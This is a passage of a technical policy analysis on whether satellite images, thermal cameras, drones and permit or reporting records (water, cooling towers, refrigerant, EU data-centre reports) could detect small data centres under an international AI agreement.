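The circle in Napa covered about 8 square kilometres, so it contained a little under one tower per square kilometre. At that density, 1,000 square kilometres of built-up land would contain nearly 900 towers. A national regulator could visit or telephone all the owners, though it would be a large task, but a foreign verifier without the right to make such enquiries would have only the pictures.

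### Can software find small sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit largely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The missed sites were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and the smallest included a university cluster.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that finds half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might reveal smaller sites.

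The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the sample contained or how often the classifier flagged buildings that weren't data centres. A classifier that flagged every large industrial building would find all the large data centres too, but it would be little use in a search.

A larger test had more encouraging results, though on an easier task. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several AI models could sort 18,756 satellite image tiles of infrastructure from seven continents into ten classes, such as airports, power plants and data centres. Each tile covers 600 by 600 metres at a resolution of 10 metres. The best model had learned from 1.7 billion ordinary web images before the researchers trained it on the tiles. It scored 77.6% on data centres, compared with 85.3% on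 airports and less than 40% on two types of electrical substation.

The score, called F1, combines the share of a model's "data centre" labels that are correct with the share of real data centres it finds. A model would score 77.6% if both shares were 77.6%. At this resolution, a 30-square-metre dry cooler covers less than a third of a pixel, so the model can't have counted fans. It must have relied on larger features, such as the roof's size and brightness and the layout of the surroundings. A small site in an ordinary building has few such features, and Guthrie and colleagues give only one score for data centres of all sizes.

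The model was also given only tiles with a piece of infrastructure at the centre, whereas a search would have to cover the offices, farms and warehouses in between. It takes about 28,000 tiles to cover 10,000 square kilometres, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% would give about 280 false alarms. The study did not measure this rate. The Federation of American Scientists study describes automated detection of data centres as still mostly conceptual, partly because other industrial buildings look so similar.

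The price of the pictures is a smaller obstacle. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the same study, so covering 10,000 square kilometres once would cost between $150,000 and a few million dollars. A state could afford that for a region of interest. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures and photograph buildings from the side, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these flights need access to the airspace, which the state under inspection can refuse.

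Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, a figure quoted by 404 Media, and 46% a year later. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, databases and social media as well as satellite images, so this growth doesn't show that satellites can find sites unaided. For example, its analysts had read that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

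Epoch AI also warns that the data centres below 100 MW missing from its catalogue could together hold significant computing capacity. 100 MW is ten times the upper limit for a small site.

### Checking a site that is already known

Pictures are much more useful for checking what an operator has declared. At Colossus, the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. An inspector could count chillers in the same way. If the operator of a declared 1 MW site reported two chillers and a photograph showed six, the difference would justify a visit.

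Outsiders can also use repeated images to check a construction timetable. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. This method works best for new buildings on empty land. A small site installed in an existing warehouse might add only a few pieces of cooling equipment outdoors.

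Finished cooling equipment doesn't prove that the computers are running. In March 2026, a drone photographed a 50 MW building at the Vineland data centre campus with all its rooftop cooling in place, five months after the building's reported start date. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded from thermal images that the building was not operational.

Pictures of cooling equipment can be better evidence of the limit on a site's computing than of how much it runs. If a building's only cooling equipment can remove 0.15 MW of heat, the building can't run 1 MW of computers for long, unless heat also leaves through openings in the walls, a shared cooling tower or a pipe to a neighbour.

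The date of the image also matters. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* used pictures to confirm that known addresses led to plausible buildings, and warns that aerial images can be out of date and may not yet show some new sites. Large data centres take years to build, so an image from last year usually shows at least a construction site. But a 0.1 MW site in a container can arrive on a lorry, so the same image might show only an empty yard.

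## What can thermal cameras measure from space, aircraft and drones?

Photographs show what cooling equipment a building has but not whether it is running. A thermal camera might show that. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because the chips give off so much heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) rates thermal satellite imaging as highly feasible. The method's value depends on how much of a site's heat a camera can record, which for a small site is a tiny share.

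### Surfaces, not air

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal camera measures this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature using a standard law of physics:

radiated power per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (temperature in kelvin)⁴

Emissivity is the thermal radiation a surface emits, as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. Paint, concrete and plants have emissivities close to 1, while bare metal can have one below 0.3.

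Thermal cameras hardly detect warm air. They work at wavelengths where air is nearly transparent, because otherwise they could not image objects through it, and a gas that absorbs little at some wavelength also emits little there. Instead, the camera detects the fans and metal casing that the hot air has warmed.

Suppose a site rejects 1 MW of heat through dry equipment, and that 200 square metres of machinery and nearby surfaces are 15 °C warmer than their surroundings. A perfect emitter radiates 418 watts per square metre at 20 °C and 510 at 35 °C. The warmer surfaces therefore radiate an extra 92 watts per square metre, or about 18 kW in total, which is less than 2% of the site's heat. Nearly all the rest leaves as warm air.

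The extra heat radiated would be even smaller than in this example, because a 1 MW dry cooler covers only about 30 square metres. At the same temperature, that area would radiate less than 3 kW extra.

The building itself reveals even less, because its roof is insulated. Through a typical modern roof, a room 15 °C warmer than the outdoor air loses about 3 watts per square metre, enough to warm the outer surface by 0.2 or 0.3 °C. At that room temperature, the warming is the same whether the room contains 10 MW of chips or a few desks. To detect the chips' heat, a thermal camera therefore needs a view of the cooling equipment, and a satellite looking straight down cannot see exhaust openings in a wall.

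### What a pixel mixes together

A pixel records the combined radiation of everything inside it, so a small hot object in a large pixel raises the average temperature only slightly. Landsat, the American satellite programme, measures surface temperature in 100-metre pixels and passes over the same place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulated surface temperatures in cities. The 200 square metres of warm equipment fill 2% of a 10,000-square-metre pixel and raise its average temperature by 0.3 °C.

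The table repeats the calculation for other site and pixel sizes. The lower figure in each range uses 30 square metres per megawatt, which covers only the machines, and the higher figure uses 200.

| Heat rejected | Warm area | Rise in a 500 m pixel | Rise in a 100 m pixel | Number of 3.5 m pixels filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 3–20 m² | About 0.001 °C or less | 0.005–0.03 °C | 0.2–1.6 |
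| 1 MW | 30–200 m² | 0.002–0.01 °C | 0.05–0.3 °C | 2–16 |
| 10 MW | 300–2,000 m² | 0.02–0.1 °C | 0.5–3 °C | 24–163 |

Random detector noise is not the main obstacle. Landsat's current instruments have noise of around 0.05 °C, so a 0.3 °C rise would stand out if everything else in the scene stayed the same.

*Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors in land surface temperature over cities often reach 3 to 5 °C or more. Part of the error comes from emissivity, which software has to estimate for pixels that contain different building materials. Part comes from the viewing angle, because a satellite passing to one side of a building sees a different mix of sunlit and shaded surfaces. Some of these errors affect neighbouring pixels equally and cancel when an analyst compares the pixels, but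 errors due to materials remain because they differ from roof to roof.

Bare metal is the worst case because it emits little thermal radiation for its temperature. At 35 °C, metal with an emissivity of 0.25 emits about 130 watts per square metre, while a painted roof at 20 °C emits about 400. The metal also reflects radiation from the sky, but a clear sky is cold, so the metal can still appear colder than the painted roof. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, a catalogue entry on a series of British thermal satellites, describes this effect in images from a test flight. The satellites' builder flew the camera over north-west England at night in a light aircraft, at 2,400 metres. Buildings that probably had metal roofs appeared dark, while some of the brightest areas were small lakes, which cool more slowly than land.

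### Two degrees around every data centre?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. It used satellite data from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid and reported that land surface temperature rises by about 2 °C when a data centre opens. By the calculation above, a 10 MW site's equipment would add at most about 0.1 °C at that scale.

The researchers started with a database of more than 11,000 data centres and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, so that other city activities would not affect the results. They removed seasonal patterns and outliers, which left 6,733 data points. For each site they then calculated:

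rise in a given month = average temperature that month − average over the previous *k* months

With *k* set to 60 months, the average rise was 2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Varying *k* from 12 to 120 months hardly changed the average. The rise appeared as a sharp step when operations began. The researchers found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some effect up to 10 kilometres away. They counted 343 million people living within that distance.

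Marinoni and colleagues compared each place only with its own past, not with places that got a warehouse or supermarket instead. The study therefore can't separate the computers' heat from the effect of covering a field with a building.

The writer Andy Masley made this objection in a blog post soon after the study appeared. He assumes that roofs and paving are on average 20 °C warmer than grass during the day. On that assumption, 25,000 square metres of new roof and car park would raise the average of a 500-metre pixel by 2 °C, because they would cover a tenth of its 250,000 square metres. The largest rise, about 9 °C, would need 112,500 square metres, which a large campus could cover. Masley attributes the warming farther away to the roads, warehouses and housing that tend to go up in the same districts.

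He also calculated whether waste heat could do it. Take a large data centre that gives off 100 MW, and suppose that every watt reaches the ground within 1.6 kilometres. The circle has an area of about 8 million square metres:

100,000,000 watts ÷ 8,000,000 m² ≈ 12.5 watts per square metre

A surface outdoors loses at least 10 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer, the rise the study shows at that distance, takes at least 15 watts per square metre. The heat would fall short of that even if all of it reached the ground, which is impossible. Masley thinks 2% to 5% is a generous estimate of the share that would reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

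The 2% to 5% is his own guess, but the argument doesn't depend on it. By the same rule of 10 watts per degree, warming everything within 4.5 kilometres by 1 °C would take about 640 MW. According to Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, most of the data centres in the study were built before the AI boom and were around 10 to 20 MW. Each one's entire heat output would be 2% to 3% of the 640 MW. Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, agrees with Masley that roofs and car parks are enough to explain the warming.

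Masley could not explain the step and called the graph "a deep mystery to me". Construction takes a year or more, so warming from new surfaces should build up gradually before the opening. He first suggested that builders add the roof and paving at the very end, but withdrew the part about roofs after readers who knew about construction disagreed. Waste heat doesn't explain the step either, because operators usually fill a data centre with servers over months or years.

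Masley points out that the opening dates may also be unreliable, since a database may record either the end of construction or the first day of computing. But date errors of several months should blur a real jump when researchers average thousands of sites. A clean step is therefore odd under either explanation and may be an artefact of the data processing, though nobody has shown that. Neither Masley nor Judge re-analysed the satellite data. The obvious test is to repeat the calculation for warehouses that opened in the same years.

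### The air downwind

David Sailor and two colleagues at Arizona State University measured air temperature directly, which avoids the problem of hot roofs in satellite pixels. According to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), they drove cars fitted with fast-response thermometers around four data centres near Phoenix between June and October 2025. Using several cars let them measure upwind and downwind of a site at the same time. The sites ranged from a single 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus and relied mainly on air cooling.

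The air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, with a peak difference of 2.2 °C, according to the summary in Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard*. The researchers could detect the effect up to about 500 metres from the perimeter. Marinoni and colleagues reported warming ten kilometres away, around sites that were mostly much smaller. The two teams measured different things, air and ground temperature, but it is hard to see how waste heat could warm the ground at that distance when the air is no longer detectably warmer beyond about 500 metres.

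The Phoenix figures may overstate the effect of the computers, because wind that crosses a data centre also picks up heat from its roof and car park. If the rise were proportional to power, a 10 MW site would warm the air downwind by 0.05 to 0.2 °C, and a 1 MW site by a tenth of that. The real pattern must be more complicated, since a small site's plume is narrow and could be fairly warm close to the fence. But a passing lorry or a patch of shade could easily produce a difference of 0.02 °C, so measuring air temperature from a car is not a promising way to find a small site.

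### Searching for warm patches

A verifier who took the 2 °C result at face value might search coarse satellite data for places that had suddenly warmed. If Masley is right, this search would find new buildings, which ordinary photographs already show.

It is more sensible to compare roofs with other roofs. In *Annual land surface urban heat island hotspot from 1985 to present*, a US Geological Survey dataset based on Landsat, Mueller, Hussain and colleagues (2019) label a pixel a hot spot if it is more than one standard deviation warmer than the average for similar land cover. This stops every roof from counting as hot merely because grass is cooler. But the threshold would be far too loose for a search. If temperatures within each type of land cover followed a bell curve, about 16% of all pixels would pass. An area of 10,000 square kilometres contains a million 100-metre pixels, so the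 search would return about 160,000 hot spots.

Raising the threshold would shorten the list but also exclude the small sites. A 1 MW site warms its pixel by at most 0.3 °C, while the temperatures of dark and pale roofs can differ by far more than that on a sunny day. The failure to detect heat from the 60 MW Brookhaven reactor in slightly coarser pixels is unsurprising.

### Why midnight is better than noon

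Zhan and colleagues report that some city surfaces are 20 to 30 °C warmer than the air on clear days. Fan equipment 15 °C warmer than the air would look cool beside a sunlit roof that hot. At night the equipment is warmer than the roof, because it stays warm as long as it runs, while roofs radiate their heat to the sky and often end up slightly colder than the air. On a 15 °C night, for example, the equipment might be at 30 °C and the roof around it at 13 °C.

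Sunlight also interferes with cameras that work in the mid-wave infrared, roughly 3 to 5 micrometres. Surfaces reflect some sunlight at those wavelengths, and during the day the camera can't separate it from the heat they emit.

The 15 °C in these examples is about right for conventional machines. ASU News reports that the condensers at the Phoenix sites blow out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than their surroundings. Warm-water liquid cooling could produce a much stronger contrast. A dry cooler supplied with water at 55 °C can heat the air to about 50 °C, so on a 20 °C night its upper surfaces might be 30 °C warmer than their surroundings. The extra radiation would be about 200 watts per square metre, twice as much as in the earlier example, but still under 1% of the heat a 30-square-metre cooler gives off. In cool weather the operator can also slow the fans, which makes the cooler very quiet but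 doesn't necessarily make it colder. A thermal camera would therefore work best on cool nights, when the fans are hardest to detect with a microphone.

Evaporative equipment shows up less well, because much of its heat leaves as latent heat in water vapour. The opening of a 1 MW cooling tower is also small, about 2.2 metres across, with an area of 3.8 square metres. If it were 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, it would raise the average temperature of a single 3.5-metre pixel by about 3 °C. A dry cooler of the same capacity would fill more than two such pixels and be hotter. In a hot desert, the tower's exhaust can be cooler than the outdoor air, in which case the tower would appear as a cold spot. An inspector might recognise the spot as a cooling tower, but couldn't tell from its temperature how much heat was leaving.

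Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre in use could be recognised by its temperature, which may stay within a narrow range all day because the chips run and need cooling constantly. That describes the inside of the building. Outdoor equipment that runs 15 °C warmer than the air would be at 25 °C on a 10 °C night and at 45 °C on a 30 °C afternoon. Its excess over the air temperature might be fairly steady, but measuring that would take several images a day and local weather data. Cold stores and telephone exchanges would show the same steadiness.

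### Satellites sharp enough to see a cooler

A small site's cooling equipment can show up in 3.5-metre pixels, since the 200 square metres of warm surface would fill about 16 of them. A bare 1 MW dry cooler is harder to detect. Supermicro's model is 12.2 metres long but only 2.45 metres wide, so it can't fill the width of a pixel. It would raise three or four pixels by about 10 °C if it lay along a single row, or twice as many by about 5 °C if it straddled two rows. A 0.1 MW site's condensers might raise one pixel by 4 °C, which is no more than the usual error over a city.

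The only satellites in these sources with such sharp thermal cameras belong to SatVu, a British company. Its first, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December. The World Meteorological Organization's OSCAR *Satellite* database lists HotSat-2 as operational, with a launch date of March 30, 2026. Commercial service began in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

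HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon local time on one side of its orbit, and so at about midnight on the other. Roofs are close to their hottest at noon, so the midnight pass is likely to be more useful. But one satellite can't cover the whole world every night, and cloud blocks its view entirely.

Thermal images from space may become more frequent. SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026 and eventually wants ten satellites that could revisit a place up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026). Hydrosat, another thermal-imaging company, is planning two programmes. In September it announced Osiris, a constellation that would cover large areas daily (Hydrosat, 2026). The other is for governments that want their own high-resolution thermal reconnaissance, according to Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering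 with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026).

The best-known thermal image of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it in December 2025 and reported distinct heat patterns across rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The company concluded that the image clearly showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

This is the seller's interpretation of its own product. The press release gives no temperatures or electricity records to check it against, and SatVu didn't name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, notes that Rockdale has a Riot Platforms mine that draws 700 MW. It adds that the image most likely dates from 2023, before HotSat-1 failed, although SatVu advertised it as "near-real-time". If the image shows the Riot mine, that site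 draws 70 times as much power as the largest small site and 7,000 times as much as the smallest. The image makes it plausible that a sharp thermal camera can tell running cooling equipment from idle equipment, but the same equipment at a small site might be three pixels long.

HotSat-2's first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two oil refineries and a gas plant. SatVu photographed one of the refineries, Hermanos Díaz in Cuba, on April 25, 2026, and concluded that it was working. Two days later, the Cuban government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil, which partly supports that conclusion. SatVu also estimated from a night image that the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running at 50% of capacity, but gave no independent figure for comparison. Refineries contain furnaces at hundreds of degrees, so success with them is little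 evidence that HotSat-2 could measure fans that are 15 °C warmer than the night air.

Researchers could run a simple, convincing test by giving an analyst night images of several dozen commercial buildings, a few of them small data centres with metered loads, and asking which were running and how hard. None of SatVu's releases describes such a test. Until somebody runs one, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) seems about right that infrared images could help to find hidden data centres, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

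### Drones and the difference between warm and cold fans

A drone can fly close enough for a thermal camera to resolve each fan. A typical drone thermal camera has 12-micrometre pixels and a 13-millimetre lens, so from 50 metres up each pixel covers about 5 centimetres, and a 90-centimetre fan would span about 20 pixels. A drone's camera can also capture walls, which a satellite mostly misses.

SynMax, which sells drone surveys, found that every cooling unit on the roof of the finished building at Vineland was uniformly cold, and judged that the building was not operational. An industry database had listed that building and a second one as operational, but the second was still steel columns and half-finished walls.

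The evidence from the finished building's roof is good but indirect. No unit on the roof was running, so the images showed no warm unit to compare with the cold ones. SynMax relied on the reasonable expectation that a working 50 MW building would be visibly hot. A building with only a few servers switched on might need just one or two of its coolers, and at a small site those could be the only evidence of activity.

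The comparison would be stronger if one picture showed both running and idle machines. Identical units have the same emissivity, view of the sky and weather, so most of the errors that affect satellite temperature readings cancel out. A drone could then help with the two chillers in the aerial photograph discussed earlier, where the inspector couldn't tell whether one was a spare. If one is warm and the other cold, only the warm one is carrying the load, but if both are warm, one could still be a spare, because some operators share the load between a working unit and its spare.

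A thermal image can also provide the temperature rise needed to calculate how much heat a fan removes at a given speed. The metal grille over a fan is close to the temperature of the air passing through it, so an inspector can estimate the air temperature from the image after correcting for the metal's emissivity. If the grille is 10 °C warmer than the intake air and the fan moves 5.2 cubic metres per second, the airflow formula gives 63 kW for that fan. An error of 2 °C in the temperature rise would change the result by 20%, much less than the fivefold range from the photograph alone.

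## Which permits and reports would mention a small site?

Thermal cameras can show that a cooler is running, but not who owns it. Paper records often give the owner, the address and the make of the equipment, and some also give a year's metered energy and water use.

Some permit and reporting laws apply to every cooling tower, while others apply only above a certain volume of water, amount of refrigerant or level of IT power. Two sites with the same computers can therefore appear in very different records if only one evaporates water for cooling.

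### Water accounts and withdrawal permits

A site of any size that buys its water has an account with a utility, which records the address, the name on the bill and the metered volume. Outsiders normally can't see a customer's bill, although in the United States a publicly owned utility may have to release it under a state public-records law. The account covers only water that passes through a meter the utility reads and has linked to a customer.

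A site that pumps its own water may need a permit. Georgia requires one from anybody who withdraws more than 100,000 gallons a day on a monthly average. A tower running at four cycles of concentration takes in about 47 cubic metres a day per megawatt of heat, so the threshold corresponds to:

100,000 gallons ≈ 379 cubic metres

379 ÷ 47 ≈ 8 MW of heat

With a PUE of 1.2, that is 6.7 MW of IT power. The result depends on how the tower runs. At two cycles, 5.4 MW of heat would reach the threshold, while at six cycles, with a quarter of the heat leaving as warm air, it would take 12 MW. A 10 MW site might or might not need a permit, therefore, but a 1 MW site would be far below the limit.

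Other places set the limit much lower. England requires a licence to take more than 20 cubic metres a day, which is enough for a cooling tower to remove about 0.4 MW of heat. Minnesota requires a permit to take more than 10,000 gallons a day or one million gallons a year. For a tower that runs all year, the annual limit is stricter and corresponds to about 0.2 MW of heat.

Water withdrawal permits name whoever takes the water from a river or the ground. If a site buys water from a city, the city holds the permit and the site doesn't appear in it. These permits can therefore help an inspector check a site with its own well, but they wouldn't cover most sites in towns.

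A tower's blowdown can leave a record too. At four cycles, a tower rejecting 10 MW drains about 120 cubic metres a day. A US site that pipes this into a river needs a discharge permit, which the public can read. A site that sends it to a sewer may face less scrutiny. Federal rules define a "significant industrial user" of a sewer partly by a threshold of 25,000 gallons of process wastewater a day. The tower's daily blowdown is about 32,000 gallons, but the rules don't count non-contact cooling water. In England, a business needs the water company's consent to put trade effluent into a public sewer, and the company must keep a public register of these consents.

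### Cooling-tower registers

When Legionnaires' disease breaks out, health officials need to find every nearby cooling tower quickly. The investigators in Napa had to compile their list from aerial images, visits and telephone calls. A register gives officials the list in advance, and a treaty inspector could use it the same way.

In Great Britain, regulations from 1992 require whoever controls a non-domestic building to notify the local council of any cooling tower or evaporative condenser. The rule has no minimum size, so it covers a 0.1 MW site with a small tower. Each council keeps its own list, and many publish theirs. An inspector searching the whole country would have to combine hundreds of lists.

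New York City began registering cooling towers in 2015, after an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the South Bronx. The city sets no minimum size for registration and publishes inspection results. New York State requires owners to register a tower's cooling capacity and intended use, which an aerial photograph can't reliably show.

France regulates cooling towers as "classified installations", its legal category for equipment that may harm health or the environment. Operators must declare a tower of any size to the state, and a tower that can reject 3 MW of heat or more needs a fuller registration. The threshold is set in heat, which is what an inspector wants to know, but it refers to the tower's maximum capacity rather than the heat it rejects on a given day.

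An inspector could compare a tower's registered capacity with the floor area of its building. A 5 MW tower on a 2,000-square-metre building has about 25 times the capacity an office that size needs, which would justify a phone call. But towers are uncommon at small sites, and these registers don't cover air-cooled chillers or ordinary dry coolers. They also rely on owners to declare their towers, so a missing entry proves little. If a tower appears in a photograph but not in the register, however, a regulator has an ordinary reason to visit.

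### Refrigerant logs, building permits and noise studies

Operators have to keep records on many chillers and air conditioners because many refrigerants are powerful greenhouse gases. The EU's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases requires the operator to keep a log for each machine whose refrigerant would warm the climate at least as much as 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For R-410A, a common refrigerant in air conditioners, that is 2.4 kilograms. Nearly any chiller with such a refrigerant would exceed the threshold, and so would many of the condensers at a 0.1 MW site.

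A site's refrigerant log lists the type and quantity of refrigerant and the dates of leak checks. The public can't see it, but authorities can ask for it. Maintenance contractors must also keep copies, so an inspector could ask a few large contractors about their customers without knowing the site's address. Most of the customers they named would be supermarkets and offices. A dry cooler has no refrigerant, so a site cooled only by warm water could have no log.

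Local authorities hold building permits, which the public can usually read. Construction work triggers the need for a permit, regardless of how much power the site uses. Permits can be very detailed. The permit document for Google's cooling towers in Omaha, for example, gives their water flow. However, a permit for one new chiller on an existing roof may look like a routine replacement.

Noise studies list the number and type of machines and often the sound power of each. The study for the planned campus in Coal City also includes the number of spare chillers, which photographs can't show. But developers usually commission these studies for large projects or where neighbours are close, so a small site in an existing industrial building may not need one.

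### What the EU makes operators report

The records above cover equipment or water, while the EU scheme also covers energy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Installed IT power is the sum of the nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment, so a site with 600 kW of equipment must report even if it usually draws 400 kW.

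The regulation requires a separate report for each physical location. With Nvidia's newest chips, 500 kW could run about 1,800 H100-equivalents. Aguirre proposes a licensing threshold of about 500 H100-equivalents, which would take only 140 kW to run, so a site could be well above that threshold and still be too small to have to report to the EU.

Each report names the owner and operator and gives the municipality, but not the street address. It also covers:

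- installed IT power and floor area
- total energy use, including fuel, and the energy used by IT equipment
- energy from backup generators
- total water input and drinking-water input
- the temperature of the waste heat and the amount reused outside the site
- the types of refrigerant, but not the quantities
- data traffic and computing capacity

The regulation bases its computing figure on SERT, a benchmark built around ordinary processors, so an inspector could learn little from that figure about how many AI chips a site holds. The energy figures are more useful, because total energy use over a year gives the site's average heat output directly.

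An inspector can also compare the entries with one another. Suppose a site reported 3,000 megawatt-hours of total energy, an average of 0.34 MW, and 18,000 cubic metres of water. Removing all that heat by evaporation would take only about 8,800 cubic metres, even at two cycles of concentration. The site might have a leak or another use for the water, or the energy figure might be too low. Microsoft's site in Jakarta also used more water than the simple formula allows, so the inspector would have reason to ask about the mismatch but not enough evidence to accuse the operator of wrongdoing.

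Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An inspector could use this record to find the meters on site and compare their readings with the report.

Operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year, so a site that opened on January 1, 2026, would first have to report by May 15, 2027, more than 16 months later. In the first reporting period, operators could leave out total energy, IT energy and water use if they gave a technical reason.

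Small sites in shared buildings are even harder to identify from these reports. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own computers in rented space. The building's operator files the report, and the regulation lets it gather customers' figures through an anonymous internal system. A customer with 1 MW of AI chips in a 10 MW colocation building would therefore appear only in the building's total. If a data centre occupies part of an office building, its operator may estimate its share of the water, so the figure may not come from a meter.

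Denmark's reporting rule, published by Retsinformation, the country's official law database, exempts data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection. A treaty verifier might care most about these sites.

### Who can read the reports

Each member state can see the reports from its own territory, and the European Commission can see all of them. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public gets only national and EU totals and averages, some broken down by size class. National averages by size or type are published only for classes with data from at least three data centres.

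A national regulator in the EU can thus check a declared site against its full report, but a foreign government or an independent researcher can't. A treaty body would need its own right of access.

The public totals can't reveal a single small site. European data centres used 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026), though that figure is based on incomplete data. A site running 1 MW of computers all year at a PUE of 1.3 would use about 0.0114 terawatt-hours, or less than 0.06% of the total.

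### Public labels for individual sites

The EU is about to make a little more information public. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give individual sites a label like those on refrigerators. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to scrutinise it, and the first labels should appear in 2027.

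The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which grades PUE and WUE from A to G. The best water grade goes to sites that use at most 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, and the worst to those that use more than 1.00. Reporting stays mandatory for sites of 500 kW or more, smaller sites may join voluntarily, and defence sites remain exempt.

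Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, objects that the label's ratios conceal how much power and water each site uses and how much waste heat it gives off (*Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, 2026). The objection is right for estimating heat, because a 0.5 MW site and a 500 MW site can have the same PUE.

The ratios would still be useful to an inspector who had one absolute figure from elsewhere. Suppose a utility recorded 13,140 cubic metres of water in a year at a site with a WUE of 1.5. Dividing the water by the WUE gives the IT energy:

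13,140,000 litres ÷ 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour = 8,760,000 kilowatt-hours

That is an average of 1 MW of IT power. If the inspector knew only that the site was rated G for water, which means a WUE above 1.00, they could conclude that the average IT power was below 1.5 MW. The calculation doesn't require guessing the cycles of concentration or the share of heat that leaves by evaporation, because the WUE already reflects both. It works only if the utility's figure and the label cover the same water and the same year.

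A water grade also suggests what kind of cooling a site has. A cooling tower that removes all the heat by evaporation uses about 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, which puts it far into the G class, while an A-rated site evaporates almost no water. An inspector who saw a tower at an A-rated site would have good reason to ask how often it runs.

### Germany and the American states

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, applies to sites with an electrical connection of at least 300 kW, excluding backup capacity. At a PUE of 1.2, that is about 250 kW of IT power. The act requires operators to publish certain figures about their sites and send them to a federal register. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires, which would imply a threshold of 500 kW. Sites between the two thresholds would then no longer have to report.

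In the United States, states make many of the rules on water, and new laws about data centres have tended to concern large ones. A 2025 Minnesota law requires an early state review of data centres that expect to use more than 100 million gallons a year. At four cycles, that corresponds to about 22 MW of heat, nearly twice what the largest small site would normally give off. Minnesota's general permit rule, which doesn't mention data centres, starts at about 1 million gallons a year.

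In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 93, a bill without such a high threshold. It would have made data centres tell their water suppliers how much water they expected to use and later how much they had used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting duties without understanding their effect on businesses.

### Three sites against the thresholds

The table assumes that each site has a PUE of 1.2 and removes all its heat in a cooling tower running at four cycles of concentration. On those assumptions, the three sites would take in about 6, 56 and 560 cubic metres of water a day. The withdrawal rules apply only if the site pumps its own water. If a site has no tower, none of the tower rules in the table would apply to it, and almost certainly none of the withdrawal rules would either.

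| Record | Threshold | 0.1 MW of IT power | 1 MW | 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility account | Any purchase of water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tower registers in Great Britain and New York City | Any cooling tower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French tower rules | Declaration at any size; registration from 3 MW of heat | Declaration | Declaration | Registration |
| Minnesota withdrawal permit | 10,000 gallons a day or 1 million a year | No | Yes | Yes |
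| English withdrawal licence | 20 cubic metres a day | No | Yes | Yes |
| Georgia withdrawal permit | 100,000 gallons a day | No | No | Yes |
| German reporting, as passed in 2023 | 300 kW electrical connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU reporting | 500 kW of installed IT power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minnesota data-centre review | 100 million gallons a year | No | No | No |

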